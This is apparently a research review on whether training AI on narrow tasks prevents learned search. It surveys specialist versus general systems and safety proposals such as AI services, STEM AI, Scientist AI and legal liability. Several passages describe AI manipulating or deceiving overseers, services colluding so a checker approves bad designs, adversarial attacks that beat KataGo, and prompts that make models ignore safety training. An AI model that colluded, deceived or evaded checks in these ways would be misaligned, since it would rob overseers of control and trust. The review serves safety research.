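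This explanation is probably incomplete. Networks with a single hidden layer have no second layer in which to combine the answers, but 19 of 40 still learned the hard task from the mixture, only more slowly. The researchers infer that the broader data also helps in some other way.

They call the task "fairly contrived" and do not know whether real tasks have similarly strong effects. The broader training mixture also added only components of the hard task, which a developer could include while still training on a single domain. The result is therefore a reason to include easy cases that hard ones build on, not evidence that a coding model needs data from unrelated subjects such as history. Guez and colleagues suspected a similar problem in Sokoban, where their small training sets may have contained too few easy levels.

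### Programming and mathematics contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth a total of 600 points. In 2024, OpenAI entered a specialised system called o1-ioi. The company built it by continuing the reinforcement learning of its general model o1 on programming problems and adding hand-designed procedures for the contest. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and chose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, close to the middle of the human contestants' ranking.

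OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this with o3, a later general model, which scored 395.64 on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI generated only about 1,000 candidates per problem with o3 and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow, simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one.

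This comparison is weak evidence about breadth. OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning, and the version it tested on the IOI problems had newer training data. o1-ioi also wasn't narrow in the sense that matters for task restriction, because it started from o1. Specialisation did help at the time. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, the extra training raised the rating from o1's 1,673 to 1,807, and the selection procedures raised it to 2,214. The more general o3 then reached 2,724.

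*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised system from NVIDIA that set a new record, scoring 535.4 on the IOI 2026 problems while the contest was under way. The best human contestant scored 498.27. This system also began as a general model. The table shows the share of points that several models earned on the 2025 problems with one generated solution per problem.

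| Model | Extra contest training | Share of points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30 billion weights | No | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30 billion weights | Yes | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, 550 billion weights | No | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, 550 billion weights | Yes | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2, a general model | No | 66.0% |

After the extra training, the small model performed slightly better than a general model with 18 times as many weights, so specialisation can save a great deal of computation. But GLM-5.2 performed best, and the larger specialist had been trained on GLM-5.2's solutions.

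The record also depended on how the researchers used the model. They compressed it to run 3.7 times as fast, although this cut its single-solution score from 59.4% to 52.8%. For each problem, they generated at least 200 candidates in each of five rounds, submitted ten per round, and used the scores to guide the next. Ficek and colleagues do not report running GLM-5.2 with the same procedure on the 2026 problems, so it is unclear whether the specialist training was necessary. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues had already reached the 2025 gold standard with gpt-oss-120b, a general model, by generating many solutions and selecting among them (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025).

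DeepMind's 2022 system AlphaCode was closer to a true specialist. DeepMind trained it on public code and then on contest problems, and it ranked around the middle of human entrants. It is too old for a fair comparison with current general models.

Systems for mathematics contests developed in a similar way. Google DeepMind's first AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, combined a hand-written deduction program with a language model trained from scratch on 100 million artificial examples. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. That July, its successor and a second system, AlphaProof, together earned 28 of 42 points on the new Olympiad problems, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

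A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. But the 2025 problems were different, and the newer models benefited from another year of progress. Google had also given its model a selection of good solutions and some advice on Olympiad problems. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, so only the first AlphaGeometry is a clear example of narrow training from the start. By late 2026 general models were solving open research problems, so Olympiad scores are no longer useful for comparing the two approaches.

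### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes far more accurately than any earlier method. It learned from about 170,000 known structures and a large collection of protein sequences, with no general text. No general model came close to its accuracy for several years, which makes AlphaFold the best-known case of a specialised system that lost little or no capability at its task by being narrow.

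General models have since begun to do some of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, in which its general models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. One experiment tested 322 small proteins designed to attach to five targets. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported a rate of 19%.

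These two percentages come from separate experiments, so differences in targets and laboratory methods could explain part of the gap. GPT-6.2, the general model, also had help from specialised models, which supplied the amino-acid sequences for the shapes it designed and chose which designs to test. In a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.

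Anthropic's Claude had a higher success rate earlier in 2026, but relied even more on specialised systems. It produced working designs for 14 of 15 targets, and about 22% to 35% of the tested designs attached to their targets. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, attributes this to Claude's coordination of existing specialised programs, guided by a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to run such a project. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, gives most of the credit to ESMFold2, a new specialised model that the prompt told Claude to use for scoring designs. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, reported in May that ESMFold2 had also generated an atlas that greatly enlarged the known range of proteins. Specialised systems are therefore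 still improving, and general models currently do some of their best protein work by using them.

In one test, however, a general model beat specialised models at their own task. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time, but only 9% when the amino acids were shuffled. This difference of 45 percentage points measures how much the model has learned about real sequences. The best open model trained only on protein sequences had a difference of 32.5 points.

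Claude probably learned this skill from sequence databases rather than from writing about biology. It did better on larger protein families, as expected if it had seen more of their sequences, and it did well even on families that no paper discusses. The GPT and Gemini models Tu tested, including GPT-6.2, scored close to zero. Broad knowledge alone evidently did not teach the skill, but it did not stop Claude from learning it once the data was available. A specialised model may therefore keep its lead in such a domain only until the developer of a larger general model adds the same data to its training set.

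General models are less reliable than specialised ones at predicting how a protein folds. Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that general coding agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but much less accurately without that access. The agents were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models mostly recall proteins from their training data. If so, their ability to match specialists on familiar proteins may not extend to new ones.

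### Weather and driving

Specialised models have performed well in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on about four decades of weather records. It beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers compared, and took less than a minute to produce a ten-day forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own similar model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Training on ordinary text would add little, because forecasts depend on measurements such as temperature, pressure and wind.

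These models still need variety within their domain. In 2025, researchers at the University of Chicago and other institutions removed the strongest tropical storms, categories 3 to 5, from a weather model's training data. The model then failed to forecast category 5 storms and underestimated their strength. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast them there because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A developer who narrowed the training data to one region's usual weather would make the model less accurate in extreme weather, when forecasts matter most.

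Driving is a less clear example. Michaud and colleagues cite it as a domain where narrow training works, since self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. This is true of most driving, which requires a car to track other vehicles and stay in its lane. But a police officer may wave traffic through a red light, or a sign may announce a diversion in words the car has never encountered. In 2024 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, published a research model built on Google's general Gemini model, partly to use Gemini's broader knowledge in such situations. Much of the driving capability lost through narrow training is probably the ability to handle these rare cases.

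### When narrow training costs little

In weather forecasting, and probably in protein structure prediction, the most competent systems are specialised, contrary to Michaud and colleagues' claim that the most competent system in any particular domain is now a general one. Both domains supply enough data to train a large network. Game programs can generate their own data by playing, and AlphaGeometry's developers generated theirs with a program. Where data is scarce, a specialised model trained from scratch lacks the benefit of pretraining, which even a pruned model retains.

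A clear score, such as the result of a game or the weather that follows a forecast, also helps because training can continue without people judging each answer. But this can't be what separates specialists from generalists, because programming contests also have clear scores and general models do extremely well in them. The difference is more likely that solving a contest problem requires understanding several paragraphs of English before writing any code, whereas a system can play Go without understanding any language.

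A specialised system is likely to give up more capability when its task often presents new situations. A machine that sorts bottles on a conveyor belt needs neither language nor much common sense, and sees nearly the same thing every day. A specialist could probably do this job as well as any general model, and more cheaply. A program that answers letters to a tax office needs to understand language and handle circumstances that its developers did not foresee. A model trained only on past letters would probably do this much worse than a general model.

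These are judgments from a handful of cases. A proper test would compare networks of the same size, trained on a real task with the same amount of computation, some on narrow data and some on broad data. Little evidence of this kind exists outside artificial tasks, so nobody can yet reliably estimate how much capability narrow training gives up.

Even the successful specialised systems are narrow only in the range of domains they cover. Go programs train on millions of different positions, and weather models on decades of global records. That is far too much variation to memorise, and it resembles the conditions under which Sokoban networks learned to plan. Their success therefore does not show that a developer can discourage search with little loss of capability. Limiting variation within a domain reduces capability much more, since CoinRun networks trained on few levels did much worse on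 new ones. Weather models may avoid this conflict between capability and discouraging search because they only predict what will happen and have no actions to search over, but a robot or a game player has to choose actions.

### Superhuman Go programs and the attacks that beat them

High average performance can also hide serious weaknesses. KataGo is an open-source Go program that combines a neural network with a tree search, and it learned mainly from games against itself. It plays far better than any human in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a second program purely to beat it. This opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surround and capture it. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late.

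The attack worked even when KataGo's search visited possible positions up to 10 million times before each move. The search relies on the network's estimate of who is winning, so searching more helps little if the network consistently rates a doomed ring of stones as safe. Other Go programs had the same weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

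KataGo's developer tried to fix this by adding positions from the attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained new opponents against the improved versions. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added positions from the newer attacks, but another opponent, using a larger, more elongated ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which was making 65,536 visits per move. The researchers also found a different kind of trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.

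The extra training made the attack less successful than against the original program, but KataGo learned to recognize particular rings better than it learned a general rule about them. Switching to a different type of network, a vision transformer, did not solve the problem.

Narrow training probably contributes to this weakness. When a strong Go program plays against itself, it seldom produces large rings of stones that are about to be captured, so the network gets little practice at judging them. Training against more varied opponents might help, but it would add the variation between instances that restricting the task is supposed to limit. Training on more domains isn't an obvious cure either, since people regularly find prompts that make general language models ignore their safety training. No general system of comparable strength at Go is known to resist such attacks, so it is unclear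 how much of the weakness comes from narrowness.

KataGo lost at Go itself, under the normal rules, after enormous amounts of training. This is a different problem from failure outside the domain, which a developer restricting a system to one task may accept or even want. How much the weakness matters depends on whether anyone is looking for it. The weather does not adapt to exploit a forecasting model's errors, but people who commit fraud will look for whatever a narrow fraud detector misses, and can reuse it until someone notices.

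## Proposals for domain-restricted AI and whether they rely on this effect

Many proposals for safer AI involve narrow systems, but few depend on narrow training to prevent search. Most allow the system to search as long as its goals, knowledge or powers are limited. The evidence that networks trained on a single game can plan therefore weakens the case for task restriction much more than the case for these other proposals.

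### One task for each system

Hubinger and colleagues suggested replacing one general system with many separate services, an idea they borrowed from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which calls it comprehensive AI services. Developers would build many systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating text or designing aerospace parts. Together, the systems could do everything people want from general AI, including developing new services.

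Drexler restricts each system's task, but not necessarily its training data. His main example is a translation system, which finishes its job once it has translated a text. It would still benefit from training on very broad text and from a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, because the texts it translates can be about anything. The 2019 argument gives no reason to expect less search inside a system trained on such broad data.

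Drexler's safety case depends more on penalizing computation and side effects during training. These penalties should remove abilities that the task doesn't need, much as the design of a race car leaves no room for a busload of passengers. Developers can set the penalty for computation well above the real price of computing if they want a more tightly focused system. The system might still plan, but the penalty would discourage it from using resources on plans outside its task. Drexler thinks developers could safely provide AI services that search creatively for new designs.

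This part of the argument has only partly held up. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but developers now routinely use one language model for translation, programming and planning. They have often found it cheaper to adapt a general model than to train a separate one for each task. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, and observed that general abilities make it easier to specialize.

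Another of his measures, giving a network an efficient outside tool during training, is more directly relevant to learned search because the network then has little need to develop the same ability internally. For example, a developer could supply a separate route planner and record every call to it. Leela's chess network developed look-ahead despite working alongside a tree search, but it had been trained to match that search's results. A fairer test would give a network access to a planner without training it to imitate one.

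### Leaving out a subject

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, who was lead author on the 2019 paper, described a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it reasons about nothing else. A model that knows little about people should be less able to deceive them.

STEM AI is narrow in subject, but mathematics alone includes endless different problems, and many require long chains of steps with many possible branches. Search should be useful under these conditions, according to the 2019 paper. Hubinger does not assume that restricting the subject would prevent search. He suggests either using the interpretability tools to rule out all mesa-optimizers, or allowing only myopic ones, whose objectives cover the current problem and nothing that happens afterwards. Even then, a model that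 works only on scientific problems could design another model that works on other things.

He also points out that STEM AI might produce enormous benefits in areas such as protein folding but could not help align later systems with human wishes, because that work requires thinking about humans. It could therefore speed up the development of dangerous technology without a matching improvement in safety.

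Hubinger discussed another proposal, microscope AI, whose safety case does require search to be absent. Developers would train a model purely to predict data, verify that it contains no optimization, and study what it has learned instead of letting it act. The training data could be broad, so they would rely on inspection rather than narrow training to exclude search. It is unclear whether they could exclude it without making the predictions worse, since a model that accurately predicts a chess master's next move may have to work out which move is best.

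A third idea in the same collection keeps an agent within its domain when it runs. Developers would train the agent for one kind of environment and teach it to halt whenever a situation differs too much from its training. The agent could still use search, as long as it stopped before applying it somewhere unfamiliar. The CoinRun agent shows why this is difficult. Moving the coin revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal, but level layouts had varied widely in training, so a detector might not have treated the coin's new position as unusual enough to halt the agent.

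*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a broader case for developing AI that does not model people. Its example is an advanced system that designs a city's transit network. If the system knows what people find convincing, it may produce a design that looks good to its reviewers but works badly. If it knows only about transport, the reviewers' approval is better evidence that the design is good. In the paper's terms, modelling humans makes the audit less independent of the system being audited.

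Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. If a mistake reverses the sign of a system's objective, a system built to solve puzzles will solve them badly, while one built to satisfy human preferences might work against those preferences. Knowledge of human psychology would also help a system hide its activity or manipulate the people overseeing it. They add that modelling people, who are agents, makes agent-like subsystems more likely to form by accident, but they think the increase is small, so preventing search is only a minor part of their case.

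One of their suggestions could even encourage search. They expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment to learn much less about people than one trained on human text and video. But the program that generates the environment can supply a practically unlimited number of different cases. The Sokoban networks that learned to plan were trained on 900,000 levels and no human text. A developer who wanted to avoid both human models and learned search would also have to limit what the generator produces.

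Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that removing information about people would be difficult. A transit network's specification has to describe some of its passengers' needs, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who designed them. Avoiding human models could also weaken oversight, because a system that people correct during training will learn something about what those people notice. Data filtering has removed knowledge of particular subjects from language models, but filtering out everything about people would leave very little text to train on.

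### Limiting an agent's knowledge and actions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own and very few possible actions. It would only develop explanations of the world and estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They divide agency into the actions available to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers that concern them, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control.

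Narrow agents are a secondary option in the paper. These agents would have goals, but developers would limit their intelligence by training them on a small dataset for one task or by distilling them from a general model. Developers would also limit each agent's actions to its job, such as driving a car or operating equipment in a drug laboratory. Bengio and colleagues state that these limits cannot eliminate the risks but might make them small enough to accept.

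Domain-restricted AI can still use search. A self-driving car has to compare possible manoeuvres, but it would be safe in the relevant sense if it lacked the knowledge and abilities to threaten human control. Similarly, the Sokoban network plans, but it is harmless because it can only push boxes.

Distillation is a less certain way to limit intelligence, since nobody has established whether it removes the general model's planning ability. Bengio and colleagues also mention limiting how far ahead an agent can plan, which might help if distillation doesn't remove that ability. A theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this idea some support because it links world models to goals that take many steps.

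Scientist AI could also check the narrow agents, blocking any proposed action that it estimates is too likely to cause harm. The checker would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. To predict the effects of a self-driving car's actions, it would probably also need to model many things outside driving. The safety of a narrow agent could then depend on a broad system that developers trust because it has no goals.

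Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could build an agent from Scientist AI, even if the model itself is not one, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and using ordinary software to carry out the answers. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen the questions and answers. They also propose laws and international agreements, because they do not think technical measures alone would be enough.

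### Narrowness in products and law

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, define generality by the number of tasks outside users can ask a system to do. By this definition, a company that offers only content recommendations is specialized, even if its model has trillions of weights and performs many tasks internally. They favour specialized systems mainly because people can specify what such a system should do, audit whether it does so, and secure it against attack. Neither this definition nor these reasons depend on how the system reaches its answers.

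The definition has a weakness, which its proponents partly acknowledge. A language model may offer a single function, predicting the next token, but users can get it to translate, write code or give medical advice by choosing the text it continues. Counting functions would make this model look as narrow as a spell checker. A safety case based on the number of services would have to count what users can get from each function.

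The European Union's AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, while its rules for high-risk systems depend mainly on how people use them. A narrow program for screening job applicants can therefore fall under stricter rules than a general model that could do the same work. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the Act restricts some specialized models more than general ones, which they compare to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on eyes.

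In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes using the law to discourage AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, the combination he considers most dangerous. Companies that build or run such systems would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable in some cases. A company could avoid the strictest rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has strong enough guarantees of safety and control.

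Aguirre also proposes limits on computing power. No more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations could go into any model's output, including its training, and no model could run faster than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Governments could adjust these initial limits. He means them as a backstop, because computing power is easier to measure than generality, although he admits that more efficient algorithms would weaken them.

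His example of a capable but narrow and controllable system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program. AlphaGo uses a tree search that its programmers wrote, so he does not require narrow systems to be free of search. He also does not treat narrowness as sufficient for safety. An expert virology system might deserve strict regulation even if it only answers questions, because its knowledge could be dangerous if misused.

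Aguirre concedes that developers may struggle to separate the three properties, since strengthening one tends to strengthen the others. For instance, a very capable general model may be easy to turn into an autonomous agent. He also suggests that a developer could use half its computing budget for general pretraining and half for a few specialized skills, producing a model that is superhuman in those skills and close to human level elsewhere. A court would have trouble deciding whether such a model is narrow, and would get the wrong answer if it looked only at the last stage of training. The court would need evidence of what the model can do outside its specialty, preferably after some further training, because narrow fine-tuning often leaves earlier abilities in place.

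| Proposal | What it mainly restricts | Does its safety case need search to be absent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task restriction (2019) | Variety of training tasks | Yes, or at least less likely |
| AI services (Drexler) | Each system's task and resources | No |
| STEM AI | Subject of the training data | In one version; another allows myopic search |
| Avoiding human models (Kumar and Garrabrant) | Information about people | No |
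| Narrow agents (Bengio and colleagues) | Knowledge and permitted actions | No |
| Specialized products (El-Mhamdi and colleagues) | Services offered to users | No |
| Liability for combined properties (Aguirre) | Legal permission | No |

### Narrow services working together

Narrow systems can be combined into a general one. Suppose one service proposes plans, another predicts what each plan would lead to, and a third scores the predictions against a goal written in plain language. A short program could pass plans between them, keep the best, and have the first service improve them. The combined system would perform general-purpose search even if search were prevented inside each service, since a user could give it a new goal by changing one sentence.

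Drexler accepts that a complete set of services would have general abilities, and that "comprehensive" in his proposal means effectively the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. He also warns that interactions between services might produce unintended agent-like behaviour, and calls for more research on how to avoid it. He nevertheless argues that developers can control a system made of separate parts more easily than a single opaque agent, because they can test each part, decide what information it receives, and see which other services it uses. A program that organizes food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery, so a call to a service for making neurotoxins would be a clear warning.

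This is a reasonable answer for search between services, because people can read the messages and the program that passes them along. Aguirre similarly argues for composite systems whose parts communicate in ways humans can follow, even if that makes them somewhat less efficient. The advantage would shrink if developers trained all the parts together for a final result and let them exchange unreadable internal signals. The combined system would then resemble one large network trained on many tasks, and the 2019 argument would apply to it as a whole.

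Services might also collude. For example, a system meant to check designs might approve bad ones from another system. Bengio and colleagues name collusion as a remaining risk of narrow agents, but Drexler thinks developers can make it very difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can observe one another's actions. He would therefore have many different systems propose answers and many others look for flaws, with no memory from one question to the next, so that one honest critic could expose collusion among the rest.

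This reply is stronger when the critics differ more. If each of three critics has a 10% chance of accepting a bad answer, and their failures are independent, all three will accept it only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same flaw, the figure could be close to 10%. Many of today's specialized language systems are adapted from the same few pretrained models, so their failures are probably far from independent. Training specialists separately on different narrow data should make their failures less alike, which helps even if they all learn to search.

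Separation also helps with ordinary security. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on Microsoft's email service, in which foreign intruders reached several American institutions through shared cloud infrastructure. They argue that close connections between the company's services put its other customers at risk. A single general model used by thousands of companies creates a similar shared weakness.

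### Whether specialists can compete

Restricting AI to narrow systems is difficult if general ones work better, because a company that accepts the restriction may lose customers to one that does not. Narrow systems still perform best in some areas, such as weather forecasting, but general models have overtaken many of them elsewhere.

There is also a statistical reason to expect general systems to do better, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss before arguing against it. Suppose a researcher takes one noisy measurement of each of d unrelated quantities, with noise of variance σ². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. But if d is at least three, multiplying the whole list of measurements x by

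1 − (d − 2)σ²/‖x‖²

gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. If the measurements are 2, 1 and 2, with a noise variance of 1, the factor is 8/9 and the new estimates are about 1.78, 0.89 and 1.78. The result is known as Stein's paradox, because it seems strange that a measurement of rainfall should affect an estimate of wheat prices.

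This gives only limited support for learning from all the data together, because the guarantee covers the total error, and the estimate of any one quantity can get worse. A hospital that needs only a good cancer detector gains nothing from better average performance across hundreds of other tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the result does not account for the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to use. Combining datasets can reveal private information, and someone who plants false data in one subject may damage a general model's performance in others.

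Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a more practical difficulty in 2020. He distinguished a task-based route to advanced AI, in which developers train a system specifically for each job, from a generalization-based route, in which a system learns broad skills and applies them to jobs with little or no specific training. Some jobs offer too little data for the task-based route. A chief executive's decisions may take years to show results, and their circumstances never recur exactly, so a network could not practice running a real company millions of times. A system that does the job well would probably have to generalize from experience elsewhere, as human executives do.

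A defender of narrow systems could divide the job into parts. One service might forecast sales, another might compare candidates for a post, and a third might draft speeches, while a person decides what the company should do. Drexler expects people to have good reasons to keep making strategic decisions themselves, because speed matters less for them than in trading or combat, the stakes are higher, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. This is persuasive for a company whose owners want to stay in charge, but less so for someone who wants to make money with as little supervision as possible and would find a general agent very attractive. Drexler thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents them, even if services could do the same useful work.

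### Who builds the specialists

If no specialized AI system exists for a new job, Drexler proposes that automated research and development produce one. Building a service involves working out what the customer wants, choosing components and training data, training the system, testing it, and correcting problems after release. He argues that separate specialized tools could do these steps, with people helping where useful. Together, the tools could supply any service on request, although no single tool could perform all those services.

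This answers part of Ngo's objection, but automated research cannot supply training data that does not exist. It could, for example, design a better simulator of companies. But an AI executive trained in it would learn to run simulated companies, and might fail in a real market for reasons the simulator's designers had not foreseen. The builder would need either a method that learns from very little data or a model that already has broad knowledge. The second option would bring back the generality that the separate services were supposed to avoid.

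The builder probably also could not consist entirely of narrow parts. Some part has to divide an unfamiliar request into tasks that suit the other tools. If a network does this, it has to be trained on a wide variety of projects and has to plan for goals it has not seen before, which is close to the definition of general-purpose search. If the 2019 argument is right, learned search is more likely in this network than in almost any specialist it helps to build.

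Drexler replies that designing a translation system with a given amount of computing power and time is itself a bounded task, which doesn't require the builder to act on the outside world or preserve itself. This reply concerns the builder's goals, not its internal methods. If it is right, his proposal can allow a general planner in the development process. This is harder for task restriction, because the search would move from the product to the system that makes it.

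People could divide up each project themselves, so all the trained parts could stay narrow. That would be slower, but possibly not by much, since developers already have to decide what a product is for. As the other steps get faster, developers will have more reason to automate dividing up the project, and a general coding model can already do much of it.

### More environments, not fewer

Developers of leading models are mostly increasing the variety of their training. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments. That December, DeepSeek described generating more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts to train its V3.2 model as an agent.

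Research published in 2026, such as *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* and *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, still aimed to make a single model useful for many jobs rather than keep its abilities separate.

A developer who cut training environments to discourage search would probably have to accept a less useful agent, and might also make the agent more likely to learn a wrong goal, as happened in CoinRun. No commercial advantage obviously makes up for these drawbacks, except where a small specialist model is cheaper to run.

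The trend also weakens an argument that had made language models look compatible with narrow services. In 2023 Drexler was reassured that these models had gained broad knowledge of the world largely without acting in it, because developers could then keep reinforcement learning focused on particular tasks. He considered this less hazardous than using it to teach general skills. By 2026 developers were using reinforcement learning across many environments to teach general skills. Limits on what a system may do, and rules about who is liable for it, can still apply to a model trained this way, but a safety case that relies on narrow training cannot.
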